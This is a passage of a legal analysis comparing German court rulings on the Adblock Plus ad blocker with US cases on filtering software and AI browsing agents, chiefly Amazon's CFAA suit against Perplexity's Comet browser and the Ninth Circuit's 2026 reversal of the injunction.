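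The judgments on Adblock Plus don't settle whether an ad blocker may bypass a publisher's lock-out of its users. In its 2018 reasons, reprinted by Universität Potsdam, the Bundesgerichtshof noted that the Cologne court had not found that the software got past Axel Springer's defenses. Eyeo therefore won as the maker of a program that blocks advertisements, and the ruling doesn't protect a program that also defeats lock-outs. In the antitrust cases, the court said that technical measures against lock-outs would probably point to unfair obstruction. That warning applies only to a dominant company, but it fits the 2018 reasoning. If publishers have to protect themselves, an ad blocker's maker can't expect the courts to let it disable that protection.

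ProSiebenSat.1 had also relied on a "virtual house right", which would let a website owner decide who may enter, as the owner of a building can. The Bundesgerichtshof didn't decide whether such a right exists. ProSiebenSat.1 couldn't have relied on it anyway, because the lower court hadn't found that the company had visibly banned ad blockers or limited access to its pages. A publisher that clearly banned ad blockers and locked out their users would have a better chance of getting a court to decide whether the right exists.

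### Whether an ad blocker alters a protected program

In 2017 the Munich appeal court also rejected the broadcasters' copyright claims, because their sites admitted people with ad blockers and only asked them to switch the software off. The judges took this as consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April 2019 the Bundesgerichtshof refused to hear ProSiebenSat.1's appeal on that point.

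Axel Springer then brought a copyright case in Hamburg, which reached the Bundesgerichtshof as I ZR 131/23. The publisher argued that a web page's code is a computer program, and that Adblock Plus unlawfully changes it in the browser's memory. Under German law, a program's rights holder decides who may copy, translate or rework it.

The argument depends on how a browser assembles a page in memory. The browser reads the page's HTML file, which contains text and code, and builds a tree of the page's elements called the document object model (DOM). It builds a second structure from the rules for colors, fonts and positions, and combines the two to draw the page. Scripts can keep changing the tree while the page is open. With an ad blocker running, the browser builds different structures from those the publisher intended, but the original file on the publisher's server doesn't change.

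The Hamburg regional court dismissed the case in January 2022, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal on August 24, 2023. The appeal judges held that reworking a program requires changing its substance, and that Adblock Plus only affected how the program ran. In their view, the structures the browser created were temporary results of running the page's code. They didn't decide whether a web page is a protected program. A faulty filter rule had also hidden some articles on one of Axel Springer's sites in 2016, but this didn't change the ruling.

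Axel Springer had made two other copyright claims. The table shows what became of all three, based on the Bundesgerichtshof's *Werbeblocker IV* (2025).

| Axel Springer's claim | Hamburg appeal court, 2023 | Position since July 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the page makes an unlawful copy of a program | The publisher consents by making the page freely available | Finally lost |
| Adblock Plus alters the program in the browser's memory | The software leaves the program's substance unchanged | Hamburg must decide again |
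| The visible page is a protected work that users copy | Axel Springer hadn't shown that the design was a protected work | Finally lost |

### What Sony v. Datel added

Between the Hamburg appeal ruling and the Bundesgerichtshof's decision, the EU Court of Justice decided a similar question about video games. Datel sold software that let players get around restrictions in games for Sony's PlayStation Portable, such as limits on a racing car's speed boosts. The software changed values the games stored in memory, but not the games' code. Sony argued that this reworked its program.

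The EU court ruled for Datel on October 17, 2024. It held that EU law protects a program's source code, which programmers write, and its object code, which a processor runs, because either can be used to reproduce the program. The law doesn't protect the program's functions. It also doesn't protect the parts people use to access those functions, if those parts can't be used to reproduce the program.

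The Datel judgment seems to help Eyeo, because people install an ad blocker to change how a page behaves on their own computers, and nobody can reproduce Bild's website from a DOM with the advertisements missing. Axel Springer answers that Datel's software changed only the data a game used, while the game's program ran exactly as written. It says Adblock Plus suppresses or overwrites instructions produced by the page's own code, so the page doesn't run as its programmers intended.

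Axel Springer supports its argument by comparing a browser to a virtual machine, software that behaves like a computer. A web page has no ordinary object code for the processor. According to the publisher, the browser's engines instead run bytecode, an intermediate form of the program, and turn it into instructions for the processor. If the bytecode or the code generated from it is protected, an ad blocker that changes either may be reworking the publisher's program.

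The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back on July 31, 2025, mainly because the Hamburg appeal judges hadn't dealt with this argument. It also found their reasoning contradictory. They had said that Adblock Plus affected only the running of the program, but also that it blocked and overwrote the publisher's commands and actively changed code. A court may assume that something is protected and then find no infringement, but it first has to identify exactly what that thing is.

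The same judges also decided the German part of the Sony case that day. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* compares the two decisions, but its title overstates the ad blocker ruling. The judges found only that the Hamburg court hadn't given good enough reasons for deciding that Adblock Plus didn't infringe copyright.

To win in Hamburg, Axel Springer would need a favorable answer to each of these questions:

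1. Does the page contain code, or produce bytecode, that copyright protects as part of a computer program?
2. Does Adblock Plus make an altered copy of that code or rework it?
3. Does Axel Springer hold the exclusive rights to it?
4. Did the changes take place without the publisher's consent and outside the exceptions for normal use of a program and for temporary copies?
5. Is Eyeo legally responsible for what its software does on users' computers?

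The fourth question looks particularly difficult for Axel Springer. A publisher that puts a page online knows that people will open it with many different browsers and settings, so a court could infer broad consent. Bild's lock-out might weaken that inference for Bild, but a site that admits everyone would find it harder to rebut.

Eyeo warned in *Landgericht Hamburg weist Klage der Axel Springer SE ab* (2022) that Axel Springer's theory could also make translation software and aids for blind people unlawful. Eyeo has an interest in making this argument, but such tools also change the structures a browser builds, so under this theory they could need publishers' permission.

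Nobody had reported a new Hamburg ruling by early December 2026.

### What is settled and what is not

Settled:

- Offering an ad blocker isn't unfair competition in itself, even if its maker charges some companies for exceptions.
- Paid whitelisting isn't an aggressive practice toward advertisers merely because they have to pay to get past the blocker.
- Unfair competition law leaves publishers free to lock out people who use ad blockers, or to charge for content.
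- For antitrust purposes, the relevant market is access to people who have installed Adblock Plus, so Eyeo's small share of all internet users doesn't clear it.

Not settled:

- Whether Eyeo dominated that market and abused its position through its fees or its criteria for acceptable advertising.
- Whether changing a page's code or structures in a browser's memory can infringe copyright.
- Whether section 95a forbids software that evades a lock-out, and whether website owners have a virtual house right.
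- Whether the result would change if publishers proved that ad blocking had made free, advertising-funded sites unworkable.

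## What American courts decided about filtering software and browsing agents

German courts decided the Adblock Plus cases under general competition, antitrust and copyright law. The United States has a statute that directly protects companies that make filtering software. It also has the CFAA, the 1986 anti-hacking statute, which site owners have used against companies that enter their systems with a user's password. Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA over the Comet browser. Amazon won in the trial court and lost on appeal.

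### Immunity for makers of filters

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but section 230(c)(2)(B) also covers filtering tools. It protects a provider of an "interactive computer service" that gives people the technical means to restrict access to material the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A neighboring provision protects websites that remove such material themselves, but only if they act in good faith, a condition the provision on tools doesn't mention.

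Congress was thinking largely of parents who wanted to keep pornography from their children, but it also wrote into the statute the broader aim of encouraging technologies that give people more control over what they receive online.

The leading case involved Zango, which gave people free videos, games and music if they agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's security program classified Zango's software as malicious and blocked it, so Zango sued Kaspersky for interfering with its business. In June 2009, Kaspersky won in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The judges held that Kaspersky provided an interactive computer service because its program regularly fetched updates from the company's servers.

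Zango complained that Kaspersky kept blocking its software even when customers tried to allow it. The court answered that an unhappy customer could uninstall Kaspersky and buy a less restrictive program. It didn't decide how much the word "objectionable" covers, because Zango hadn't properly argued on appeal that its software wasn't objectionable.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. He imagined a browser whose maker secretly filtered search results to remove sites that criticized the company or favored its competitors. The statute's wording arguably protected such filtering too, and customers can't switch to a better filter if they don't know what theirs is hiding.

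Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell programs that remove malicious software. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging Enigma's products as "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had done this to hurt a competitor. A district court dismissed the case, relying on *Zango*, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in September 2019 by two votes to one. The majority held that a filter's maker can't treat software as objectionable merely because it competes with the maker's own.

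Malwarebytes said it had legitimate reasons for flagging the programs. The court left that question for later because judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the statute contains no exception for rivalry. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020, Justice Clarence Thomas observed that the lower court's majority had relied heavily on the statute's purpose.

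Losing the immunity doesn't make a company liable. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let Enigma pursue its claim that labels such as "malicious" and "threat" were false statements of fact, but it treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion. The exception is fairly narrow. A district court upheld Malwarebytes' immunity against Asurvio, which sold software for updating drivers, because the two companies didn't compete directly.

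These rulings would give the maker of a browsing agent a reasonable defense if a shop sued because the agent hid sponsored listings its user disliked. The defense would be much weaker if the maker ran a shop of its own and the agent left a competitor's $9 batteries out of the comparison. It would also help little in a dispute over an order, since the statute protects restricting access to material, which buying something doesn't do.

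### Automatic ad-skipping on television

The satellite broadcaster Dish Network introduced a video recorder called the Hopper in 2012. If a customer switched on a feature named PrimeTime Anytime, the recorder saved the evening programs of the four big American networks every night. A second feature, AutoHop, skipped the commercials during playback of most of these recordings, usually starting the next morning. Dish employees marked where each commercial break began and ended, and Dish sent the markings to customers' recorders.

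Fox sued for copyright infringement and breach of contract, and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the disputed conduct while the case continued. The district court refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in July 2013. Fox argued that Dish made the recordings, since Dish chose which networks the feature covered and how long the recordings lasted. The judges thought the customer made them, because the system recorded only after the customer enabled it.

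The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people may generally record television programs at home to watch later. The Ninth Circuit applied that ruling to Dish's customers. The court also found that skipping the commercials didn't infringe any copyright Fox held, because Fox owned the copyright in its programs but not in the advertisements between them.

In 2015 the district court cleared AutoHop but ruled against Dish over copies of Fox's programs that its technicians had made to check that AutoHop worked. The companies settled in February 2016. Dish agreed not to offer AutoHop for Fox programs until seven days after they were first shown, having already accepted similar delays in deals with the owners of ABC and CBS. Dish needed the networks' permission to carry their channels, so the networks could negotiate limits on AutoHop that Fox had failed to get through copyright law. Makers of independent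 ad blockers don't usually need anything from the publishers whose ads they block.

### The tool for unfollowing everyone

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to use section 230(c)(2)(B) before anyone had sued him. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would unfollow all of a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages, leaving the news feed almost empty without ending any friendships. Users can do this by hand, but it takes a long time if they follow hundreds of accounts.

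Zuckerman had reason to expect trouble because in 2021 Facebook had sent a legal threat to Louis Barclay, a British developer who had released a similar tool, and banned him permanently. In May 2024 Zuckerman asked a federal court in California to declare that section 230 protected his extension and that the extension wouldn't violate the CFAA or California's computer crime law.

Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that the court couldn't judge a tool that didn't exist. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed and dismissed the case without prejudice in November 2024, which means Zuckerman may sue again once the facts are more definite. The dismissal left his legal theory untested, so he would have to build the extension without knowing whether he would be liable to Meta for it.

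His theory matters for browsing agents because the extension would have clicked a button hundreds of times in the user's account and changed what Facebook had stored there, rather than just hiding content. A court that called this filtering might extend the immunity to some of what agents do. But the extension's clicks would all have been meant to reduce what the user saw, while agents usually click for other purposes.

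### Permission under the anti-hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue under it if a violation cost them at least $5,000 within a year. The statute doesn't define authorization or specify what happens when a customer gives permission and the website's owner refuses it.

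The Ninth Circuit considered that conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in 2016. Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. In late 2008, it offered a prize to users who recruited their friends, and it sent invitations through the users' Facebook accounts with the users' agreement. Facebook told Power in writing to stop, then blocked its internet address, but Power switched to others.

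The court accepted that Power could at first reasonably think it had permission from Facebook's users, but their permission wasn't enough after Facebook sent its letter. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban that person, whatever the friend has agreed to. A platform could revoke a third party's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power eventually had to pay Facebook about $80,000.

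The comparison assumes that the friend sent to fetch the jewelry brings a gun, which most people wouldn't do. A bank might have no good reason to ban a friend who came unarmed. The court didn't require Facebook to have a good reason, and Amazon could later claim the same freedom to turn Comet away.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't violated the CFAA. It described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't enter a computer system or a particular part of it. Someone who is allowed in doesn't violate the Act just by having a bad motive. The majority feared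 that the government's reading would criminalize a great deal of ordinary computer use.

But in a footnote, the justices left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and written policies do too. A shop's letter telling an agent's maker to stay out might therefore be enough to close a gate, or the shop might also need a password or a block.

In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit applied the test to public pages. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn ordered it to stop. The court upheld an injunction that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, because the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open, which have no gate to raise or lower. The judges quoted law professor Orin Kerr, who had written that a barrier such as a password separates open spaces on the web from closed ones.

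hiQ still lost the dispute. Later in 2022 the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on its scraping. A company can evidently win on hacking law and then lose under a contract.

For the person buying batteries, these cases separate a shop's public pages from those behind a password. Anyone can look at the product pages, so using an agent only to compare prices there carries little risk under the CFAA in western states. The cart, saved addresses and payment cards require a login. The customer may log in, and Amazon's case was about whether Perplexity was also accessing the account.

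### The injunction against Comet

Amazon filed its suit in San Francisco in November 2025, alleging violations of the CFAA and of California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It asked for a preliminary injunction at the same time. To get one, Amazon had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, that the balance of hardships favored it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

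Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's request for an injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. Her order covered only the password-protected parts of Amazon's website, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). She called it a close question but found that Amazon was likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorized Perplexity and that its customers' permission didn't change this, which was essentially the rule from *Power Ventures*.

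Before the order could take effect on March 17, the Ninth Circuit suspended it for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Comet's users could therefore legally keep using it to shop at Amazon.

A different panel heard the appeal on June 11. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, and he said much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. His analogy resembles the safe deposit box in *Power Ventures*, and it would have helped Amazon. Judge John Hinderaker doubted that a 1986 law suited the problem. "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" he asked, according to Stockopedia. One of the judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, Law360 reported.

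Kerr (2026) discussed the case in *AI Agents and the CFAA* a week after the hearing. He has long favored an agency test for shared passwords. Someone who logs in with another person's password is authorized while acting as that person's agent, and loses that authorization by using the account for other purposes. Under this test, Perplexity would be authorized when Comet bought the batteries a customer had asked for, but not if the company used the same login to collect Amazon's prices for itself.

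Kerr's test has the advantage that it depends on whether the software was working for the customer. But it doesn't fit easily with *Power Ventures*, where the court let Facebook overrule its own users. The Ninth Circuit avoided that difficulty by deciding the appeal on a different point.

### Why the court held that the customer enters the store

The panel ruled for Perplexity on August 4, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), no court had previously decided whether an AI agent that helps someone use a website "accesses" it under the CFAA. The judges thought Chesney had erred before she reached the question of authorization, because a company needs authorization only if it enters a computer, and in their view Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's.

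They began with the fact that Comet is a local agent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that only the customer's browser requests pages from Amazon, while the assistant's screenshots and instructions pass between the customer's computer and Perplexity's servers.

The legal argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization.
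2. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system or a part of one.
3. "Whoever" covers people and companies. The assistant is neither, so it can't be the one that enters.
4. Perplexity is a company, but its servers never communicate with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions isn't entry.
5. The customer's browser enters Amazon's system because the customer wants something there. The customer is therefore the one with access, and the assistant is the customer's tool.

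McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the third step: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". By this reasoning, a more advanced model would still be a tool unless Congress changed the definition.

The judges left *Power Ventures* in place, as a three-judge panel normally must. They said the earlier court had mostly discussed authorization and barely considered access. The facts also differed, because Power had connected to Facebook from its own IP addresses, which Facebook could try to block.

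Perplexity also could not rely fully on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision about a browser extension called UpVoice. The court found that one version of UpVoice collected only data that Meta had already sent to the user, without contacting Meta's servers. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that, in the Ninth Circuit's view, Comet's assistant did more than this passive collection. An ad blocker that hides part of a page after it arrives is closer to that version of UpVoice than Comet is.

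EFF had argued in its brief that Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon's computers. It welcomed the ruling as a commonsense interpretation of a statute that courts have often applied less sensibly.

### Perplexity's control over the assistant

Amazon's main objection is that the assistant stops working without Perplexity's servers, even when the customer and the browser are still there. The judges accept much of this. In a passage quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), they say the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

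Perplexity had compared the assistant to a browser's autofill, which enters a saved address when the user reaches a form. Amazon answered, according to ZwillGen's summary, that autofill doesn't decide where to go next. Perplexity's servers choose each click, so Amazon argued that the law should treat the clicks as Perplexity's.

The objection is a good one, because the path that messages take can't be the whole test. A criminal who secretly takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank has entered the bank's system, even if the criminal's own machine never contacts the bank. Comet's case differs because the customer who owns the laptop asked for the visit. The ruling is more convincing if it rests mainly on that request, with the path of the messages as supporting evidence.

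On that reading, the hard cases are those in which the customer asked for very little. One is Amazon's example of a user who types "order paper towels" without naming a shop. It would be more troubling if a company like Perplexity used a customer's signed-in browser for its own purposes, such as checking prices overnight. The company's servers still wouldn't contact Amazon's directly, but nobody could say that the customer had wanted to visit Amazon.

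Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use, and to ask who really controls what the agent does. The first is much easier to do. A company can reroute its traffic to satisfy the ruling without giving customers any more control. This part of the ruling offers little help to companies with cloud agents, which contact websites from the company's servers.

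Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the decision in McCarthy's post, compares it with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* from 2007. The facts of that case are unclear, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets quickly and relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to examine more closely what an agent's maker does to help its users, and he thinks a maker that does too much will become the one legally responsible, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

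### Criminal penalties and California law

The rule of lenity gave the panel a second reason to read the CFAA narrowly. Under that rule, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favor of the defendant. The rule also affects civil suits under the CFAA, because courts must interpret the statute the same way in civil and criminal cases.

The judges were especially concerned about customers. If Perplexity entered Amazon's computers illegally whenever someone used the assistant, that person might have committed a crime by helping. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way. It also said that holding Perplexity liable would take the statute far from its purpose of stopping people from breaking into computers.

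This argument is persuasive against Amazon's reading of "access", but it fits poorly with the court's own conclusion. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, then the customer needs the authorization. A shopper with a valid password and an account in good standing presumably has it, and the Ninth Circuit said in *Power Ventures* that breaking a site's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. But Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring computer access claims against Perplexity's users. A customer who kept logging in after Amazon had personally told them to stay away would be at more risk than one who only ignored a clause in the terms.

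The text of the CDAFA made Amazon's California claim seem slightly stronger. The statute defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer or causing it to process data, and it also covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause all of this. But the judges held that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and they again identified that person as the user.

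They gave this claim much less attention than the federal one. If Perplexity's server sends the command to click "buy", both the customer and Perplexity arguably caused the resulting request to Amazon. The opinion doesn't really explain why only one of them can have caused it.

### The balance of harms

A court can refuse a preliminary injunction because the company asking for it doesn't need one yet. Chesney had found that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm and that Perplexity had made clear it would continue unless she stopped it. McCarthy calls her findings on harm and the public interest thin and largely circular. They depended on her view that Perplexity was breaking the law, so they lost most of their support when the panel rejected that view.

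The Ninth Circuit also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant gave its customers a worse shopping experience, but the judges considered this more abstract than the harm a shop suffers when customers receive the wrong product. They also expected customers who had a poor experience to blame the assistant, since those customers had chosen to use it. Amazon's evidence on security was limited too.

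That last point could change, because the court judged what Amazon had proved by March 2026. A large theft of customers' data through an agent would give a later court much better evidence. The reasoning about blame is also a little optimistic, since a customer who gets the wrong batteries may well complain to the shop that delivered them.

On the public interest, the panel said an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The panel canceled the injunction and returned the case to Chesney.

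### What Amazon can still do

In a passage McCarthy quotes, the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They decided only what access means under the CFAA for this assistant on Amazon's website, given the evidence then available. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they predicted that Amazon would probably lose these claims but didn't finally dismiss them. The panel's reading of the statute binds lower courts in the Ninth Circuit, but not courts in other places such as New York or Texas.

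The ruling doesn't give Comet a right to access Amazon's store, so Amazon may still try to detect and block it. For now, though, Amazon can't use the CFAA to punish Perplexity if the block fails. European banks, by contrast, have to give a licensed payment service access when the customer has agreed.

The decision's most important limit is in a footnote, where the court wrote that Amazon may still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Amazon's terms already require agents to identify themselves and to leave when asked, so the company could close the account of a customer who sends an unlabeled agent, or sue that customer for breach of contract. Goldman worries that if such terms are easy to enforce, people could become liable for ordinary browsing because they hadn't checked the rules of every site they visited. But Goldman also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes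 very clearly, and that site owners need some legal support against hostile visitors.

Few companies want to sue their own customers, so Amazon is more likely to pursue Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini lists several theories the court left open:

- **Interference with contract.** Amazon could argue that Perplexity knowingly leads customers to break their agreements with the store. Amazon's repeated warnings would help show that Perplexity knew about the terms. Amazon would still have to prove damage, and the appeals court wasn't impressed by its evidence of harm.
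- **Trespass to chattels.** This old claim covers interference with someone's movable property, including servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court required actual damage to the computer system or its functioning. An agent that opens about as many pages as a shopper would is unlikely to cause any.
- **Circumvention.** American copyright law has a ban much like Germany's section 95a. Comet did get past Amazon's block, but Amazon would have to show that the block protected copyrighted material and not just its shop.

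The first of these looks the most promising for Amazon, and the outcome in *hiQ* suggests that a contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. However, hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement itself. Amazon's agreement is with its shoppers, so Amazon has to show that Perplexity either accepted the terms too or wrongly caused shoppers to break them.

### The case since August

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling, according to FindLaw. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon's description of Comet's assistant as "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10 and left the ruling in place, MediaPost reported.

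Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to reopen the question of who accessed Amazon.com, because the panel relied on a particular account of how the browser, the assistant and the servers communicate. Amazon's own expert had earlier conceded that Perplexity's machines sent no direct requests to Amazon.com.

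Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that can shop for its users. Meta had just launched Muse and had declined Amazon's request to exclude its store. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they sit in secure storage that the agent can use without reading.

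An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison works best for an app that lists restaurants and takes orders under its own name, and less well when customers use their own accounts at a shop that already serves them.

From September 20, Amazon showed customers who sent Muse to its store a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". In the notice, Amazon reminded them that they had agreed to those conditions, but it didn't mention hacking.

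## Which ad-blocker rulings carry over to browsing agents

Since 2015, Bild has shown a notice to readers who use ad blockers and used its own code to turn them away. Amazon also turned visitors away with its own code, and neither company asked a court first. Judges have mostly let companies offer ad blockers, but their rulings don't require any publisher to admit the people who use them.

### Freedom from suit and a right of entry

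A garden's owner can't sue a passer-by for looking in from the street, but may put up a fence. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld called a freedom like the passer-by's a privilege. He used the word "right" only where somebody else has a duty, such as a landlord's duty to let a tenant in.

In the ad-blocker cases, judges ruled that Axel Springer couldn't use unfair competition law to stop Eyeo from offering Adblock Plus, but said publishers could lock out its users. The August 2026 ruling for Perplexity similarly protects the company from Amazon's anti-hacking claims for now, but Amazon may still try to block its Comet browser.

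The data company hiQ came closer to having a right of access while an injunction kept LinkedIn from blocking it, but it eventually lost that protection. In Europe, legislation gives licensed payment services a right to access customers' bank accounts.

A privilege helped the makers of ad blockers a lot, because an ad blocker needs very little from the publisher once the page has arrived. An agent buying batteries needs the shop to accept the login, fill the cart, take the payment and ship the order. The shop can refuse at any of these steps without suing anyone, so shoppers would gain less than readers did even if every ad-blocker ruling applied to agents.

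### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An agent that ignores the sponsored listings on a results page does much the same job as an ad blocker. The German court held that a publisher has no right to make readers look at advertisements, and that reasoning applies whether the software deletes a banner or skips a sponsored listing. But the court also said that Eyeo had only supplied a product, whose use was up to the user. That is harder to say of an agent like Perplexity's, because Eyeo's software works on the user's device, whereas Perplexity's servers choose each click, so the company takes part in every task.

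In ProSiebenSat.1's case, the German courts left open whether site owners have a "virtual house right" to decide who enters. That question arises again when an agent enters an account. A shop that protects accounts with passwords and names agents in its terms could present the facts the broadcaster lacked. American courts have been lenient about public pages, but that leniency doesn't extend to pages behind a login. Behind a login, a local agent has to rely on the Perplexity ruling, which depended on who enters the shop's computers, not on filtering.

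Browsing agents can buy things, which ad blockers don't do. In a 2012 dispute over an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice said that a declaration sent through a computer system comes from the person using the system. Under that reasoning, the customer would normally be the buyer when an agent orders batteries. The ad-blocker cases don't help with a mistaken order, however, because they involve a publisher losing ad views rather than a customer being charged for the wrong batteries and a shop having to handle the return.

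Comet also sends screenshots of the customer's screen to Perplexity, which an ad blocker doesn't need to do. Amazon (2025) complained in its cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. Both could be true, since the terms may permit more collection than the software carries out. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide what Perplexity may do with the screenshots it receives.

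An agent can also answer its user's question without the user visiting the site, which weakens the German court's recommended remedy of locking out people who use ad blockers. A lock-out makes readers choose between their ad blocker and the article, but an agent that meets the notice might take its answer from another site without telling the user. The court's principle that competition law doesn't preserve existing business models would still apply, but its factual finding might not, because the lower court had looked for evidence that ad blockers were making free, advertising-funded content impossible and hadn't considered software that reads on people's behalf.

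### Whether a site could ban ad blockers through its terms

Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, thinks Amazon's theory would reach ad blockers too. He sets out its logic roughly as follows:

1. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and forbid them to get around a block.
2. Comet identifies itself as Chrome and has got around Amazon's block.
3. Perplexity is therefore responsible for whatever harm Amazon says it suffers when customers use Comet.

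This argument doesn't depend on AI, so a newspaper whose terms banned ad blockers could use it against the maker of Brave. Such a lawsuit assumes that a site may use its terms to dictate what software visitors use, and that the software's maker is liable when a customer breaks those terms. Rescorla rejects both assumptions. He understands why site owners would rather sue the maker, since they would otherwise have to pursue visitors one at a time.

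This is a strong objection to any claim based only on a site's terms. But a court could accept a clause that protects customers' accounts and still reject one that protects advertising revenue. It could also take into account that an ad blocker never places an order. Amazon's theory wouldn't then automatically lead to a ban on ad blockers, but judges would have to decide which clauses to uphold.

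Rescorla also answers Amazon's point that the assistant stops working without Perplexity's servers. Perplexity could put a less powerful model on the customer's laptop, and the agent would then work without those servers. He doubts Amazon would be any happier. He thinks where the model runs is a commercial choice that has little bearing on who is responsible.

Rescorla concedes that the same is true of where the requests come from. If the maker of a browser with no AI used it to relay the maker's own traffic through customers' computers, he thinks most technologists would say that the maker, rather than the customer, was visiting the websites, much as nobody says an internet provider visits every site whose traffic passes through its routers. An agent's maker could do the same, so traffic from a customer's computer doesn't prove that the customer directed it. Ad blockers rarely raise this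 doubt because they mainly cancel requests.

### When a maker's help makes it responsible

In McCarthy's post on the ruling, law professor Eric Goldman compares Perplexity's case with two earlier disputes over who had carried out an act that used a company's technology. One concerned Cablevision, a cable company that offered a video recorder as an online service. It kept customers' recordings on its own servers, yet a federal appeals court in New York held in 2008 that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. The judges contrasted a machine that automatically obeys a command with an employee who operates a copier at a customer's request.

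The Cablevision ruling helps the makers of agents, even those that run agents in the cloud, because Cablevision's equipment was in its own buildings. But recording a program requires no further choices once the user has selected it. An agent told to "order paper towels" may have to choose the shop, the brand and the quantity, which is closer to what an employee does. The person who presses the button also isn't always the only one the law treats as acting. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which streamed television to subscribers, was itself performing the programs, even though each subscriber chose what to watch.

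Goldman's other comparison is *Ticketmaster v. RMG*. Ticketmaster won that case against a maker of ticket-buying software that, as he understands the facts, also kept helping brokers avoid blocks. He asks whether the Perplexity ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win under some other law. The rulings might be consistent if a maker becomes responsible once its help crosses what he calls an "undefined and currently invisible line". He warns that courts would then reach conflicting results and that these cases would be expensive to defend.

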